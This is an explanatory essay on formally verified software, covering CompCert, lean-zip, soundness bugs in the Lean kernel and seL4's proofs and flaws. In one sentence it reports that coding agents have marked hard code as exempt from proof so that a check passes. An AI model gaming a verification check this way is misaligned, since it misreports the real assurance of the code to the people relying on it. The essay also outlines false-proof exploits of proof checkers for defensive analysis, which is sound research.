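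*Intent Formalization* (2026) suggests that for many programs, settling the most ambiguous points in a request is enough. For the sorting routine, a tool could ask whether a number that appears twice in the input should appear twice in the output, and most people could answer without reading any logic. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish their standards in a form that a prover can use, so that nobody has to translate the prose, and that several agents work independently from the same standard. Philipp's suggestions suit cryptography, which has precise standards, but offer less to a company whose access rules are mostly unwritten.

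### Rules that suit every program

Optimists can answer much of this by pointing out that many important security properties don't depend on what a program is for. No program should write outside its arrays or use memory that it has released, so experts can define memory safety once and apply the definition to both a browser and a booking system. Philipp's agents could prove such properties for all his network protocols without a formal account of what the protocols were supposed to achieve. Spring, though a pessimist, accepts that people often agree on what counts as a vulnerability. For example, nobody needs to consult the owner's policy to know that a program that manages encryption keys shouldn't reveal the private ones.

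This reply covers a large share of serious flaws in older C and C++ software, because many of them are memory errors. It does not cover WPA2, where the missing rule concerned the order of events in a protocol, or the module in Philipp's collection that combined the parts of a key in the wrong order. A general property also protects only the code that somebody proves it for. The verified compression library lean-zip, for example, shipped with a parser that had no proof.

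Confidentiality is harder to state in general terms. To apply the rule that one user's view must not depend on another user's secrets, somebody has to say which data are secret and which exceptions to allow. A login page has to reveal whether a password was correct, and a theatre's website has to reveal that another customer has booked seat 14. A rule that covers only outputs also misses leaks through channels such as timing, which most models of hardware leave out.

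Browsers are a favourable case because the rule against one site's scripts reading another site's data is the same across the web. But sites can also choose to share data with one another, and a browser can't detect whether an owner turned sharing on by mistake.

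## CompCert, lean-zip and the software that proofs rely on

Even a proof of the right property can fail to protect a program, because the computer doesn't run the source code that the proof describes. The proof about the theatre's booking program showed that its loop never writes outside the seating plan. That holds for the running program only if the compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, translates "less than" correctly. If a faulty compiler turned it into "at most", the proof would still be valid, but the running program would write over the list of staff who can issue refunds.

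The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for a proof's conclusion to hold, but that the proof does not cover. It usually includes the compiler, software libraries, the operating system, the processor and the program that checks the proof. An exhaustive search of a finite machine's states also has a trusted base, which includes the search program and its description of the machine. Nobody can remove the base entirely, so what matters is how often it fails and whether it is easier to secure than the program that relies on it.

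### A compiler with a proof

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and his colleagues first released in 2008. They wrote most of it in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. Donaldson gives its size as 42,000 lines, of which about 6,000 are the compiler, 4,000 define the meaning of the languages it translates, and 32,000 are proof.

The theorem covers any C program that CompCert compiles successfully and that never does anything the C standard leaves undefined. For such a program, the observable behaviour of the assembly code is exactly what the C source requires. The condition about undefined behaviour matters for security because writing past the end of an array is undefined, and the theorem guarantees nothing about a program that does it. If an engineer proves that the C program never does it, the two proofs together extend that guarantee to the assembly code.

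The proof didn't cover the whole compiler. Unproved code read the C text at the start and printed the assembly instructions at the end, and a separate program then turned those instructions into an executable file.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, their random C program generator. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output. A compiler whose output disagreed with the majority probably had a bug, so they could find bugs without knowing the right answer in advance. The comparison is valid only if each program has a single correct meaning. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined and 52 unspecified, so much of Csmith's 40,000 lines of code exists to avoid them.

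Over three years the researchers reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

CompCert had bugs too, but all of them were in unproved parts. Six were in the code that read the C text. One test program compared −1 with a value that is always 0 or 1, so −1 should always be smaller, but the compiled program got the opposite result. CompCert had presumably treated the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into the largest number available, much as the coffee machine's balance wrapped round to 255. Two more bugs produced a PowerPC instruction containing a number too big for its 16-bit field, because the formal description of the processor left out that limit. The next program in the chain rejected the instruction, so these two bugs did no harm.

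The researchers used about six years of processor time to test CompCert and found no bugs in its middle part, which rearranges programs to make them faster and has been proved correct. They had designed Csmith mainly to find bugs in that part of a compiler, and had found some in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they tested in which they could find no wrong translations.

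Csmith could not generate programs with strings, floating-point numbers, recursion or function pointers, so it left some of CompCert untested. Testing also greatly improved the unproved compilers. In an experiment with a million random programs, the wrong-translation rate fell from about 0.2% in the oldest version of LLVM to 0.0002% in the newest, partly because its developers had fixed bugs that Csmith found. That is good enough for most programmers, but it is less reassuring in a browser, which compiles scripts written by strangers, because an attacker can search for a program that the compiler gets wrong.

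### What still went wrong in CompCert

CompCert's developers responded by verifying more of the compiler. They added a verified parser in 2014 and a verified type checker in 2015. In 2021 they added a proof for bit fields, which store small numbers compactly.

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviews all the unproved parts of CompCert and the bugs found in the compiler. Most of the bugs were in the code that expands and prints assembly instructions. CompCert printed the inputs to one rarely used arithmetic instruction in the wrong order. A fork of CompCert for another processor printed "nand" (not-and) as "and". A routine for copying blocks of memory produced wrong code on four kinds of processor when certain registers overlapped. Monniaux and Boulmé found no bug in a proved part.

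Some errors in CompCert's formal descriptions of processors had not yet caused any damage. For several instructions, the description left out a register that the instruction overwrites, but the compiler happened not to keep anything important there. A developer could still have added a standard optimisation that uses the register, proved it correct and released a compiler that generated faulty code.

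Another gap is that CompCert's model of a computer has unlimited memory, so a request for more always succeeds. On a real machine the request can fail, and careful programs check for that. In theory, an optimisation proved correct in this model could delete the check as unnecessary, but Monniaux and Boulmé know of no optimisation in CompCert that does so.

They also considered errors in Coq itself, which has had about one critical bug a year. They thought it highly unlikely that one had affected CompCert, because its developers would have had to trigger the bug by accident, in a way that looked innocent to readers and survived testing. This argument is sound for honest authors, but it doesn't cover an author who is searching for such bugs.

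Monniaux and Boulmé complain that specialists focus too much on the logical foundations, where nobody had found a bug affecting CompCert, and too little on the routine code that prints instructions, which ordinary systematic testing would improve. They say that many orders of magnitude fewer bugs have been found in CompCert than in ordinary compilers. Part of that difference must come from CompCert's smaller size and fewer users, but those factors don't explain the location of the bugs as easily.

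CompCert's developers released version 3.16 in September 2025 and version 3.17, which fixed a few minor bugs, in February 2026. In March 2026 CompCert qualified for use on a flight computer in ATR 42 and 72 airliners. According to the CompCert project, this was the first time that using a particular compiler could count towards the certification of critical flight software.

seL4's engineers check the output of an ordinary compiler instead of using CompCert, partly because CompCert's definition of C might not match the one in their own proofs. This kind of gap between two correct proofs affected Wi-Fi.

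### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system is a group of computers that work together, for example so that data survive when one of them fails. Such systems are hard to get right because messages between the computers can arrive late, arrive twice or disappear. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and documentation, simulating network and disk faults, and checking whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

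| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once |
| Tools that run the proof checker | 3 | An operating system signal during a check could make the tool pass an incorrect program |
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Chapar applied an old update again if the network delivered it twice |
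| The proved protocols | 0 | |

The connecting code usually failed because its developers had assumed something untrue about the world outside the proof. Verdi's developers assumed that one read from the network would return a client's whole request, so the server crashed when only part of it had arrived. Chapar's algorithms were proved correct for a network that never loses or repeats a message, but its servers sent messages in a way that allows both.

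One of Verdi's bugs was a security vulnerability. A client could write a request so that the server treated part of it as separate commands. The proof of the underlying protocol was correct, but it didn't cover the code that packed and unpacked requests.

Fonseca and colleagues searched for errors in the protocols for more than eight months and found none, although mature distributed systems without proofs have many. The bugs they did find were in a few hundred lines of code, a tiny part of a trusted base that includes whole operating systems. They built a testing tool that concentrates on that code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

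These results come from three research prototypes, and Fonseca and colleagues warn that they may have missed bugs in the rest of the trusted base because they looked mainly at source code and specifications. But the pattern is similar to CompCert's. If it holds for other verified software, people and AI models looking for bugs can concentrate on a small amount of code.

### lean-zip and 105 million tests

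*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an AI agent's test of lean-zip in April 2026. Ten other AI agents had written lean-zip, a file compression library, in Lean and proved it correct without human help. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns exactly the original data.

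The blog's author first removed the theorems, specifications and documentation, so that the agent, a Claude model, wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent set up 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs and check for failures, to test six parts of the library that read or write data. It also wrote 48 test files based on known flaws in zlib, the standard compression library. In about 19 hours the fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times.

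They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they did find one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs. When a program asks for an array, the runtime adds a little space for bookkeeping. If the requested size is close to the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to a small number, and the runtime sets aside far too little memory. The data then overflow into adjacent memory. Every version of Lean up to that time had this flaw, and a proposed fix soon followed.

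The other bug the agent found was a denial of service, a flaw that lets someone stop a program from working. It was in lean-zip's archive parser, which nobody had proved anything about. The parser accepted the content size recorded in a file without checking it, so a tiny file with a recorded size of exabytes would make the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` tool checks the recorded size against the size of the file.

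Both sides of the argument about verification can cite the result. Supporters can say that the verified code survived more than 100 million attempts to break it, while C compression libraries have had serious memory errors for decades. Sceptics can say that one agent took only a weekend to find two flaws in a program with a machine-checked proof, and that one of them affected other Lean programs. The author finds the clean result for the application code more remarkable, and concludes that verification is only as strong as the questions people ask and the foundations they trust.

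The test is better evidence for Lean as a programming language than for the proofs. Like safe Rust, Lean prevents most memory errors even in unproved code, and the unproved archive parser had no memory error of its own. The agent's tools mostly checked for crashes and memory errors rather than for incorrect output, which the proofs rule out.

A flaw in the shared runtime endangers every program that relies on it, but one repair protects them all once their developers rebuild them. That makes the runtime a good place for both defenders and attackers to spend money.

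### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The case for AI-written proofs depends on the checker being right. In Lean and Rocq, this is the *kernel*, a fairly small program that checks every step of a finished proof.

The nearly century-old Collatz conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean, produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it and reported no extra assumptions. Nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, also accepted it.

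Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the disproof to a flaw in the kernel and reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement that is false by definition. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts this proof will accept any theorem, including one about a program's security. In the public advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) used the flaw to prove that 0 = 1.

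The flaw was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logic, and concerned data types defined in terms of other data types. To handle these, the kernel builds a simplified helper type that omits some of the details a user supplies. The kernel checked only what remained, so an invalid expression in the omitted part could go undetected. Lean's normal interface catches such expressions, but a proof can include code that sends definitions directly to the kernel.

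Nanoda checked the place that the kernel missed, but it had an unrelated flaw elsewhere. Because of that flaw, it wrongly accepted the hidden expression in the Collatz disproof, so the disproof passed both checkers. Somebody had reported the nanoda flaw, and Bailey's project had repaired it, about a week before the Lean report, but the version that accepted the disproof was slightly older than the repair. In the forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes an account by Leo de Moura, Lean's creator, which says that Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report.

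Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report, and the release notes from Lean (2026) date the corrected version to the same day. The flaw later received a number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, as Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* records.

A false proof that a file parser is safe would attract far less expert attention than a disproof of a famous conjecture, and a company might rely on it for years. Brossard describes how a project could download a Lean library whose hostile code runs while Lean checks the project and makes the kernel accept false theorems. The danger exists even without a human attacker, since coding agents have already marked difficult code as exempt from proof to make a check pass.

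### More flaws, and a short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

The Collatz case was one of several that summer. Three days before Kumar published his disproof, Lean (2026) released a fix for a different kernel flaw, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit that flaw only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel. In its 10 August release, Lean (2026) listed 12 changes to make proof checking safer. Five of them fixed flaws that could let a false proof through, and two of those flaws affected even people who used comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs.

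The release notes from Lean (2026) for 21 August describe several more, some of which OpenAI's internal models had found. In one case, the kernel saved time by storing the results of its comparisons, and if it had found a equal to b and b equal to c, it treated a as equal to c. But the kernel's comparison is conservative by design and sometimes fails to recognise that two expressions are equal, so its answer about a and c depended on which comparisons it had made earlier. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to build two different false proofs.

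Another flaw began in the runtime, as lean-zip's had. The runtime counts how many places are using each object so that it can release the object's memory when none are. The 32-bit counter could overflow on a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The runtime could then release memory that the kernel was still using, and an attacker could extend this into a proof of "False", which would let them make the proof checker accept any statement.

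In September the security company Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem as a joke with a serious point. Anthropic's real formal proof of the theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the short proof exploited a function that extracts part of a string. Lean gives this function a logical definition for proofs and a fast compiled version for programs. When asked for text at an extremely distant position, the logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. Combining the two answers gives a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including Fermat's theorem.

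The problem was outside Lean's kernel. Lean users can choose to run compiled code and accept its answer as an assumption, which means they must also trust the compiler. Lean records this assumption, so anyone who listed the assumptions behind the "proof" would have seen it. Trail of Bits found the problem while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean's developers merged a fix for the related memory error about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch after five days.

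Monniaux and Boulmé had warned of this kind of mismatch between a proof assistant's logic and the code that runs, but they had found no bugs from it in CompCert and thought it a low priority. Their priorities made sense when the main danger was an honest mistake, but AI models can now search for contradictions with little effort, so the obscure parts of the trusted base need as much attention as the ordinary ones.

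### Smaller, more numerous and verified checkers

Proof assistants already try to keep their kernels small, so that there is little code to get wrong. But large proofs take a long time to check, and features that speed up the kernel, such as Lean's stored comparisons, also make it more complicated. Coq gained two fast evaluators, and people found critical bugs in both, including one that allowed a proof of "False" from a data type with more than 255 cases. A 300-line checker like the one Tegmark describes would avoid much of this, but it would probably be too slow for 13 million lines of proof.

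Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found similar bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle, which was used for seL4.

Running several checkers helps if their flaws differ. The 2026 flaws in Lean give some idea of how much:

| Flaw | Where it was | Would another checker have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Collatz disproof, July | Kernel | An up-to-date nanoda, yes; a week-old nanoda and lean4lean, no |
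| Wrong test for whether an expression is a proposition, August | Kernel | Nanoda, no; lean4lean, probably |
| Stored comparisons, August | Kernel | Nanoda, yes |
| Overflowing counter, August | Lean's runtime | Nanoda, yes |
| Errors in old versions of an arithmetic library, August | GMP, an outside library | Any checker that doesn't use the library |

Nanoda would have stopped most of these false proofs. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer for a random program, which also supports checking proofs with several programs.

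But a second checker helps less against deliberate attacks than against random mistakes. If two checkers each miss one invalid proof in a thousand, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a million. An attacker, however, can look for a flaw in each checker separately and exploit both in a single proof, as in the Collatz disproof. This takes roughly the effort of finding both flaws, plus some extra work to combine them. A third checker adds the effort of finding one more flaw, but doesn't multiply the total by a thousand.

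Still, this favours defenders if adding another checker takes them less effort than breaking it takes an attacker. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that runs many checkers on the same tests, lists more than two dozen, including versions in Java, Python, COBOL and Fortran. Some are adaptations of others, so they are not fully independent. Users also have to keep every checker up to date, as the Collatz case showed.

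Another remedy is to verify the checker. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a checker for Lean written in Lean, and its developers have proved part of the theory behind it. The paper explains that such flaws tend to survive where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong, so nobody wrote a test. This fits the 2026 cases well. A complete proof that the checker is correct would rule out mistakes like the missing check behind the Collatz disproof, because that was an error in implementing Lean's rules.

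Lean4lean was not yet a good example of this. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, it derives directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. De Moura's account confirms that it had the Collatz flaw, because its developers had copied the relevant part. Lean4lean also runs on Lean's runtime, which suggests that an overflowing counter could corrupt it too.

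Even a fully verified checker would rest on something unproved. Someone has to check the proof about the checker, and a checker that checks its own proof could be wrong both times. Its developers can use a different proof assistant for that, but they still need a working processor. A 1931 result by Kurt Gödel also implies that if Lean's logic is free of contradictions, Lean cannot prove it. Verifying the checker therefore shows only that it follows the rules of that logic. Mathematicians have good reasons to trust those rules, which caused none of these flaws.

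Repairing a checker is at least simpler than repairing most software. A kernel flaw doesn't invalidate proofs that don't depend on it, so users can install the corrected kernel and recheck their old proofs, as Brossard recommends. Any proof that depended on the flaw will then fail. Rechecking takes only computer time, even for very large proofs, and nobody has to identify the invalid ones beforehand.

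## seL4: what was proved and what was found outside the proof

In CompCert and the three distributed systems, nearly all the bugs people found were in code that the proofs didn't cover. The operating system kernel seL4 is a harder test of that pattern, because its proofs run from security properties down to machine code and companies have used it in products for years. In 2026 Anthropic reported flaws in the parts of seL4 that the proofs don't cover.

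### A kernel with very little in it

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, where code can read or change anything in the machine. The Linux kernel includes device drivers, file systems and networking, so a mistake in a camera driver can give an attacker control of the whole computer. A *microkernel* contains only the functions that need this privilege. Everything else runs as ordinary programs, which the microkernel isolates from one another.

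Gernot Heiser works at UNSW Sydney with the group that created seL4. In *seL4* (2026), he applies a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code to mainstream operating systems, which have tens of millions of lines. He concludes that these systems must contain thousands of faults, even if code has improved since the rule appeared.

seL4 has 10,000 to 12,000 lines, about a thousandth of a mainstream kernel. Its designers left out everything that a program outside the kernel could do instead. seL4 lets programs call and signal one another, controls which memory each can see, limits their processor time and passes on interrupts from devices. It doesn't even decide who gets memory. When the computer starts, seL4 hands all the free memory to one ordinary program, which divides it among the rest. A program that wants a new thread has to supply the memory for the kernel's records about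 it, so no program can crash the system by making the kernel run out.

Programs access objects through *capabilities*, tokens that each specify one object and what the holder may do with it. Suppose the caterer's coffee machine ran on seL4, with one program for the display and another for payments. The display program could hold a capability to send messages to the payment program but none for the memory that stores the balance. An attacker who took over the display program could send strange messages but couldn't write a new balance.

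Keeping a kernel small makes a proof feasible, because the effort grows with the square of n, the length of the specification. Small size alone doesn't make a kernel safe. Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in three commercial microkernel systems, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx. Splitting a system into k equal modules could in theory reduce the proof effort from n² to k × (n/k)², or n²/k, so ten modules would need a tenth of the effort. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, since the modules' specifications would almost certainly add up to more than the original. Splitting wouldn't help much inside seL4 anyway, because the few functions left in a minimal kernel depend heavily on one another.

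### From security rules to machine code

The functional correctness proof links the C code to an abstract specification by refinement, as in the coffee machine example. The team finished it on 29 July 2009, when they removed the last "sorry", which the proof assistant Isabelle accepts in place of a missing proof.

That result covered the kernel's C code. The original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. The compiler was the most worrying of these because GCC, which seL4's developers use, has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and might interpret an ambiguous C construct differently from the proof. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler. After GCC compiles the kernel, a separate set of tools proves that the machine code behaves as the proof says the C code does. The tools check this one translation, so the result doesn't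 depend on GCC compiling other programs correctly.

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* says that two of the tools in this step, the automatic solvers Z3 and SONOLAR, offer less assurance than Isabelle. The precaution is still worthwhile. When the developers added support for GCC 14, they had to work around a bug in version 14.2 that mistranslated a seL4 function for RISC-V processors.

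A kernel can correctly implement a bad specification, so seL4's proofs also cover security properties of the specification itself. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, a page from the group that built seL4, lists a 2011 paper on integrity and a 2013 paper on information flow. Integrity means that a program can't change data without authorisation, and confidentiality means that it can't learn another program's information without authorisation. There is also a proof of availability, which means that a program can't interfere with other programs' access to resources. All three properties are proved for the specification, and functional correctness extends them to the code.

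The guarantees in these theorems depend on how the system is set up. If a designer gives two programs write access to each other's memory, the kernel will allow them to use it. Confidentiality holds only between domains, which are groups of programs that take turns on the processor according to a timetable. Until 2026, developers had to compile a single timetable into the kernel and keep it for the life of the system, which made the guarantee awkward to use. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of seL4's verification, reports that it has added and verified a way to change timetables. A system can now give its programs long turns while it starts up and shorter ones afterwards.

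For some configurations there is also a verified program that sets up the system when the computer starts. The developer writes a description of which component may access what, and the program provably puts that arrangement in place, but the description still has to be right.

### The cost of the first proof, and the bugs it found

The first proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle for about 8,500 lines of C. Those figures exclude the reusable tools and libraries. Including them brings the total to about 20 person-years, which gives Kleppmann's figure of half a person-day per line of C. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. Heiser argues that the effort was no greater than for traditional high-assurance engineering, which provides no guarantee, but he accepts that only something as reusable as a kernel can justify it.

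Testing and early use had found 16 bugs in the C code before the team began to verify it. The team found another 144 during verification, most of them mundane, such as typos and misread specifications. Testing and early use had therefore missed nine in ten of the 160 bugs, even though the program was small and its programmers were experts.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, and no integrity defect since the team finished the integrity proofs. The foundation exists to promote seL4, but the code and proofs have been public since 2014, so an outsider who found a counterexample could publish it. The foundation also acknowledges that people have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel.

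The developers still run hundreds of tests after every change. Some test the code that the proofs assume is correct. Others check whether the specification describes what the developers wanted, which no proof about the code can establish.

### What the proofs take for granted

The main proof assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code (processor instructions written by hand) and about 1,200 lines of boot code are correct. The assembly code handles entry to and exit from the kernel and direct access to the hardware, and the boot code prepares the kernel to run. The team proved an earlier version of the boot code correct against a detailed specification, but the current theorem starts after the boot code has finished.

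The proof also assumes that the hardware works as formally described. This includes the processor's caches, which hold copies of recently used data, and a similar store of memory address translations. The kernel has to tell the processor when to refresh these copies. The proof assumes that the kernel does this correctly and that the refresh operations don't affect it in any other way.

The assumption about devices matters most to people who build systems on seL4. Network cards, disks and many other devices can write to memory without going through the processor. seL4 can stop a driver from overwriting the kernel, but a faulty or hostile driver could instruct its device to do so. For the proof to hold, somebody must also verify the drivers of such devices. Some machines have a unit that restricts which memory each device can reach, and it contains a bad driver if the system uses it properly.

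Confidentiality also depends on the assumption that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel. The foundation knows this is false, because the model leaves out timing.

The foundation asks readers to trust the team more directly about the kernel's own memory accesses, which depend on address translations that the kernel controls. The team identified the conditions under which this causes no trouble and proved that seL4 meets them, but Isabelle didn't require them to identify every condition. The foundation also assumes that Isabelle's logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked the proof properly, and it advises anyone who is worried to look at the hardware and low-level code first. The events of 2026 support that advice for seL4, though the false proofs in Lean are a reason not to ignore the proof checker.

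### Which versions have which proofs

seL4 is verified only in particular configurations, each a combination of processor type and optional features. The coverage in December 2026 is as follows.

| Configuration | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, the original version | Functional correctness, machine code, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Functional correctness, machine code, integrity, confidentiality |
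| 64-bit Arm in hypervisor mode | Functional correctness, integrity and, since August 2026, confidentiality |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality version | Functional correctness, since June 2026 |
| 64-bit Intel, without virtualisation | Functional correctness |
| Any processor, with one kernel running on several cores | Nothing |

Hypervisor mode is a processor feature that helps a kernel run *virtual machines*, which behave like separate computers with their own operating systems. The British agency NCSC paid for the 64-bit Arm proofs. The confidentiality proof, which Proofcraft announced on 21 August, matters because 64-bit Arm processors are in most phones and many newer cars.

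The mixed-criticality version is for machines in which a vital task shares a processor with less important ones. Heiser's example is a control loop that needs 20 milliseconds of processor time in every 100. If the loop always had priority, the computer could lose network packets while it ran. The mixed-criticality kernel can let a network driver interrupt the loop, but for no more than two microseconds in every ten, so the loop still finishes on time. Heiser expected a proof in 2027. Proofcraft completed the functional correctness proof for RISC-V on 29 June 2026 and is adapting it to 64-bit Arm. As in 2009, the work exposed bugs, which the developers fixed in the next release.

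The lack of a multicore proof is a serious limit, since nearly every phone, laptop and server has several processor cores. The existing proofs assume that nothing else changes the kernel's data while the kernel is working. With two cores, a program on one can call the kernel while it is still working on the other. seL4 has a multicore version that uses a lock to prevent clashes, but it is unverified. In July 2026 the developers fixed a flaw in that version on Intel processors that could make a program resume at the wrong instruction if it entered the kernel at an unlucky moment.

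Proofcraft is working on a different design, in which each core runs its own copy of seL4. An application can then use several cores while each copy of the kernel works alone, much as the existing proof requires. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's AI-written proof for the teaching system xv6 covers eight cores, but xv6 is simpler than seL4, and its proof doesn't rule out programs learning one another's secrets.

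### The flaws that came to light in 2026

seL4's developers publish the security flaws they fix, along with the configurations affected. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release*, from 2024, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release*, from 2025, both describe critical crashes that affected only unverified configurations. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), dated 22 July, describes three security flaws, and two of them reached verified configurations.

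| Release | What could happen | Where the flaw was |
|---|---|---|
| 13.0.0 | A program could crash the kernel | Unverified configuration (64-bit Arm without hypervisor mode) |
| 14.0.0 | Faulty records about virtual machines could crash the kernel | Unverified configuration (Intel with virtualisation) |
| 16.0.0 | A virtual machine and the program managing it could together run their own code inside the kernel | Unverified configuration (Intel with virtualisation) |
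| 16.0.0 | A program with enough authority could crash the kernel through a cache operation | Assumed code in verified configurations (32-bit Arm without hypervisor mode) |
| 16.0.0 | One program could overwrite a value that another had left in a register | Assumed code in verified configurations (32-bit and 64-bit Arm in hypervisor mode) |

The Intel flaw was the worst, since code that runs inside the kernel can do anything. It had been there since version 13.0.0 and is the kind of flaw one would expect in complicated, unverified code.

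The cache flaw arose because the kernel didn't check whether a block of memory was still in use before carrying out a cache operation on it. If the memory was no longer in use, the processor raised an error inside the kernel and the whole system stopped. The proof had assumed that cache operations have no such effect. The theorem is still true, because it only covers machines on which that assumption holds, but a verified 32-bit Arm system could still have crashed.

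Whether a proved property failed therefore depends on whether the property is read together with the proof's assumptions. Nobody found a step where the verified C code departed from its specification. But Heiser's article describes the proof as ruling out kernel crashes, with the assumptions set out elsewhere, and in every release before July 2026 a program with the right capabilities could crash the kernel. The register flaw is similar. It had affected 64-bit Arm since version 9.0.0, so it was already in the code when Proofcraft finished the integrity proof for that processor in 2025. The proof assumed that the kernel completely saved and restored a program's registers when switching to another program.

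Neither flaw was easy to exploit. The crash required an authority that the two common toolkits for building seL4 systems don't give to their components, and the register flaw required precise timing and gave the attacker limited influence. The foundation rated the crash critical and the register flaw medium.

Version 17.0.0 followed later in the year. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the developers concentrated on fixing unverified configurations and auditing the code in verified configurations that lies outside the proofs. The announcement thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues in a "constructive, actionable and useful way", and recommends that users upgrade because some of the changes affect security. It reports no failure of a proved property, and credits the audit with strengthening the parts of the kernel that the proofs do not cover.

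This is close to the best result that supporters of verification could have hoped for. The search for flaws in seL4 now concentrates on a small, documented part of a small program, where the number of flaws is limited and each repair reduces it. But "verified" doesn't mean that an owner can stop installing updates. The foundation doesn't report how thoroughly Anthropic examined the proved code, so the lack of findings there adds only a little to the evidence from the proof.

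The foundation believes that researchers could in theory reduce the remaining assumptions further by verifying the assembly code, cache handling and boot code, because other groups have done so for separate systems. The xv6 proof, for example, covers a kernel's assembly code as well as its C. Doing the same for seL4 would have seemed hard to justify when each line took half a day to prove, but it now looks like an obvious job for AI agents directed by an expert.

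### The helicopter that testers couldn't take over

HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), the DARPA project that davidad cites, began in 2012. Its engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. They verified only part of it. On the helicopter's mission computer, they used seL4 to separate the critical software from less important components. The camera software stayed on Linux, inside a virtual machine.

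In 2015 DARPA gave a team of professional attackers six weeks to try to reach the helicopter's flight controls. The team started with access to a non-critical part of the computer system, which a real attacker could not count on having. They failed, Quanta Magazine reported in 2016. Before the engineers rebuilt the software, such a team could have taken over the aircraft fairly easily.

A further test used a helicopter flying over Arizona in February 2017. Gerwin Klein and other seL4 developers described it in *Communications of the ACM* the following year. The attacks came from rogue camera software and from a virus on a memory stick plugged in during maintenance. They compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its course safely and the safety pilot didn't have to touch the controls.

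These tests don't establish Davidad's claim that HACMS produced software free of exploitable bugs. The attackers exploited the camera software, but the engineers had prevented a break-in there from spreading. For a helicopter, this is arguably more useful than perfect camera software, and much cheaper.

A failed attack is also weak evidence that no successful one exists. The foundation lists the cache flaw as present in all earlier versions of seL4 for 32-bit Arm, so kernels from the HACMS years already contained it. The testers may have had no way to use it, since it depended on the processor's mode and on capabilities that a well-designed system withholds. Still, this critical flaw remained in the kernel throughout HACMS and for years afterwards, in a part that everybody knew the proofs didn't cover. Heiser mentions a public contest at the 2021 DEF CON conference, where DARPA invited hackers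 to steal a drone protected by seL4. Nobody succeeded, but that is weak evidence too, because conference visitors have only a few days.

Davidad would do better to cite the verified code itself. Attackers and researchers have had since 2009 to find any departure from its specification, recently with AI's help, and the seL4 Foundation knows of none. That supports his view that the defender wins, at least for about 10,000 lines of C on a single core, when the hardware and the assumed code work properly. His claim is much broader, since it covers software in general.

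### Everything above the kernel

seL4 protects programs from one another and has no effect on mistakes within a program. If the payment program in the coffee machine has the original bug, it will still pour a second large coffee for a guest with one token. seL4 only guarantees that a fault in the display can't change the balance except by sending a message that the payment program accepts. Anjana Rajan, a former White House cyber official, put the general point in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), where she wrote that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability".

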